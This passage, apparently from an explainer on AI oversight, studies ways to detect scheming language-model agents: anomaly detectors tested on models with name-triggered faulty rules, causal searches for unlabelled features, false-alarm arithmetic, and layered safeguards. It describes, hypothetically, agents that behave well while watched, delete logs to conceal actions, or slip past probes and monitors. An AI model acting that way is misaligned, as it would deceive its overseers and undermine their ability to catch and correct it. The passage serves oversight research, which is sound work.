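where μ is the average of the trusted values and Σ describes how they vary together. If both variables are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If the image variable is two above and the weight variable two below, it is 8.9. Neither value is remarkable alone, but the combination hardly ever occurs in trusted recordings. Inspectors can notice this without knowing what either variable means.

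*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this distance to models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. The detector learned only from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then had to separate hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding only to the names. When they replaced each name with a set of 16 names, detection became harder on most tasks.

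With the new names, the distance measure averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. The best detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic. On the two other tasks where Llama had learned Bob's rule, the detectors averaged 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

One result is encouraging for the vault case. On Mistral, the distance measure worked about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the correct answer (0.83) as when it didn't (0.79), so it could flag an answer that looked fine but was produced in the wrong way. However, the measure may have responded to the model recognizing a Bob-like name rather than to the faulty rule itself.

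### Harmless novelty

An anomaly detector measures how much a computation differs from normal, and most differences are harmless. A new lamp in the vault would change how the predictor computes the image. A coding agent's activations would also shift if a customer asked for a program in an unfamiliar language.

Johnston and colleagues ran into this problem by accident. In their science questions, more than 99 percent of the trusted examples had the answer "true" and more than 99 percent of the test examples had the answer "false". So even Alice's normal answers differed from the trusted ones, and the average score on Mistral was 0.52. A task about city populations had a similar shift, but Mistral's average there was 0.91, so novelty doesn't always make the method fail.

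Inspectors could widen the baseline to include new languages and new lamps, but every addition might include something bad. If the agent was already scheming when they recorded the baseline, the detector would treat scheming as normal. People can check the easy cases in the vault, but it's much harder to check that an agent behaved well for the right reasons, since a scheming agent would behave just as well while being watched.

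Johnston and colleagues think the method may be useful where stakes are low and operators can learn from each anomaly. They expect high-stakes uses to need better detectors and better tests. The experiments show that an uninterpreted signal can sometimes pick out a faulty computation, which refutes premise 4 as a general rule. But they used small models and simple triggers, so they provide little evidence about detecting a capable schemer.

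### Searching by causal effect

Pierucci and colleagues would search for alien concepts by looking for structures that recur, affect the model's behavior when researchers change them, and are hard to label consistently. Researchers would try to interpret these structures only after finding them, if at all.

Most of the work would be ruling out flukes. Researchers would compare the effect of each change with the effects of changes in random directions, check that they hadn't just garbled the model's language, and confirm the effect on data not used to find the structure. Pierucci and colleagues suggest summarizing the result with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the structure has a specific effect divided by the probability of the data if it doesn't.

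Take feature 4,117, the coding agent's unexplained feature. Suppose that removing a random direction changes the agent's next command 10 percent of the time, and that the rival hypothesis gives this feature a rate of 40 percent. Inspectors remove the feature in 20 new tasks, and the command changes in 9. The Bayes factor is

(0.4 / 0.1)⁹ × (0.6 / 0.9)¹¹ ≈ 3,000

which is strong evidence that the feature matters. A full analysis would average over many possible rates instead of assuming 40 percent. Either way, the number doesn't indicate whether the concept is alien or whether the effect is dangerous.

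So far this is a research program. Pierucci and colleagues call it an abstract framework, and all their examples of alien concepts are hypothetical. They also say that Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are not evidence of an alien concept.

The search would also find many structures that don't interest inspectors. One possible effect the paper gives is a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". To find schemes, inspectors would have to choose effects that worry them, such as deleting logs or copying passwords, and trace these back to their internal causes. As with probes, they would then be applying the human concept to the agent's conduct. If an agent were still waiting for its opportunity, inspectors would have no such conduct to trace.

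### Why most flags would be false

Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 percent of the dangerous transcripts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million transcripts, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

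95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 percent

or about 1 in 106.

Catching every dangerous transcript would raise the share of flags that are real to only 1 in 101. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise it to nearly half, so inspectors gain much more from a lower false-alarm rate than from a higher detection rate.

Current probes fall well short of the 95 percent in this example. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. At 47 percent, 1 flag in 214 would be real. The 1 percent is also a rate per answer, and an agent may write a hundred messages in one session. If each message had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 63 percent of harmless sessions that long would contain at least one false alarm.

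### Sorting flags without an interpretation

The obvious next step is to read the 10,094 flagged transcripts, which would take one person about 21 working weeks at five minutes each. A language model could do the first reading, but it would check for conduct that people have taught it to recognize, and its advantage would disappear if the conduct looked innocent.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, requiring both to agree would leave about 90 correct flags and 100 false alarms. If it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain. Johnston and colleagues found that most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors based on how much each part of the network influenced the output differed more from the rest, but simply combining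 the two kinds didn't improve performance.

Inspectors could also group flags with similar activations and check a random sample from each group, but a harmless sample wouldn't show that the rest of the group is harmless. Suppose one group of 8,000 flags contained all 95 real flags. A random sample of 50 would miss every real flag 55 percent of the time.

Experiments on individual cases are more informative. Inspectors can rerun the agent with the reviewer away, with a second copy of the log that it can't delete, or with the feature that set off the detector removed, and see whether its action changes. If the agent stops deleting the log when deletion no longer hides anything, they have good evidence of concealment. They have to suspect that the behavior involves reviewers and logs, which are familiar concepts, but they don't have to understand what the feature means.

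### What an unexplained flag would justify

In the example, a flag raises the probability of danger 94-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 106, but the transcript is still almost certainly harmless. If holding a command for review costs $5, the hold is worthwhile whenever the harm it would prevent exceeds about $530. Many commands that delete files or send data outside a company would meet that standard, but a directory listing would not.

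The same flag could not justify withdrawing a model from use. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that people need evidence that a detector provides a useful signal before they take costly steps such as pausing deployment. The error rates were given here, but nobody knows them for real scheming because nobody has a labeled set of real schemes. If the true detection rate were 1 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate, a flag would carry no information.

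### One safeguard among several

These weaknesses matter less if nobody relies on a detector alone. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper, argued in 2025 that interpretability need only be one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues also discuss combining interpretability with tests of behavior.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence, which they consider far out of reach. They find the weak hope more plausible, which is that a detector adds some evidence to an audit even if it responds to general misbehavior rather than to lying specifically. But they never trained models to evade their detectors, so even the weak hope is untested against models trained that way.

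The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three safeguards each miss 40 percent of attacks, then 6.4 percent of attacks get past all three when their failures are independent, and 40 percent do when they all miss the same ones.

Alien concepts would make different safeguards more likely to fail together. A probe trained on labeled lies and a monitor that reads transcripts both depend on what people already recognize as deception, so a scheme unlike any known example could get past both. A rule that prevents the agent from deleting any log doesn't depend on recognizing deception, because it blocks the deletion regardless of what the agent was computing.
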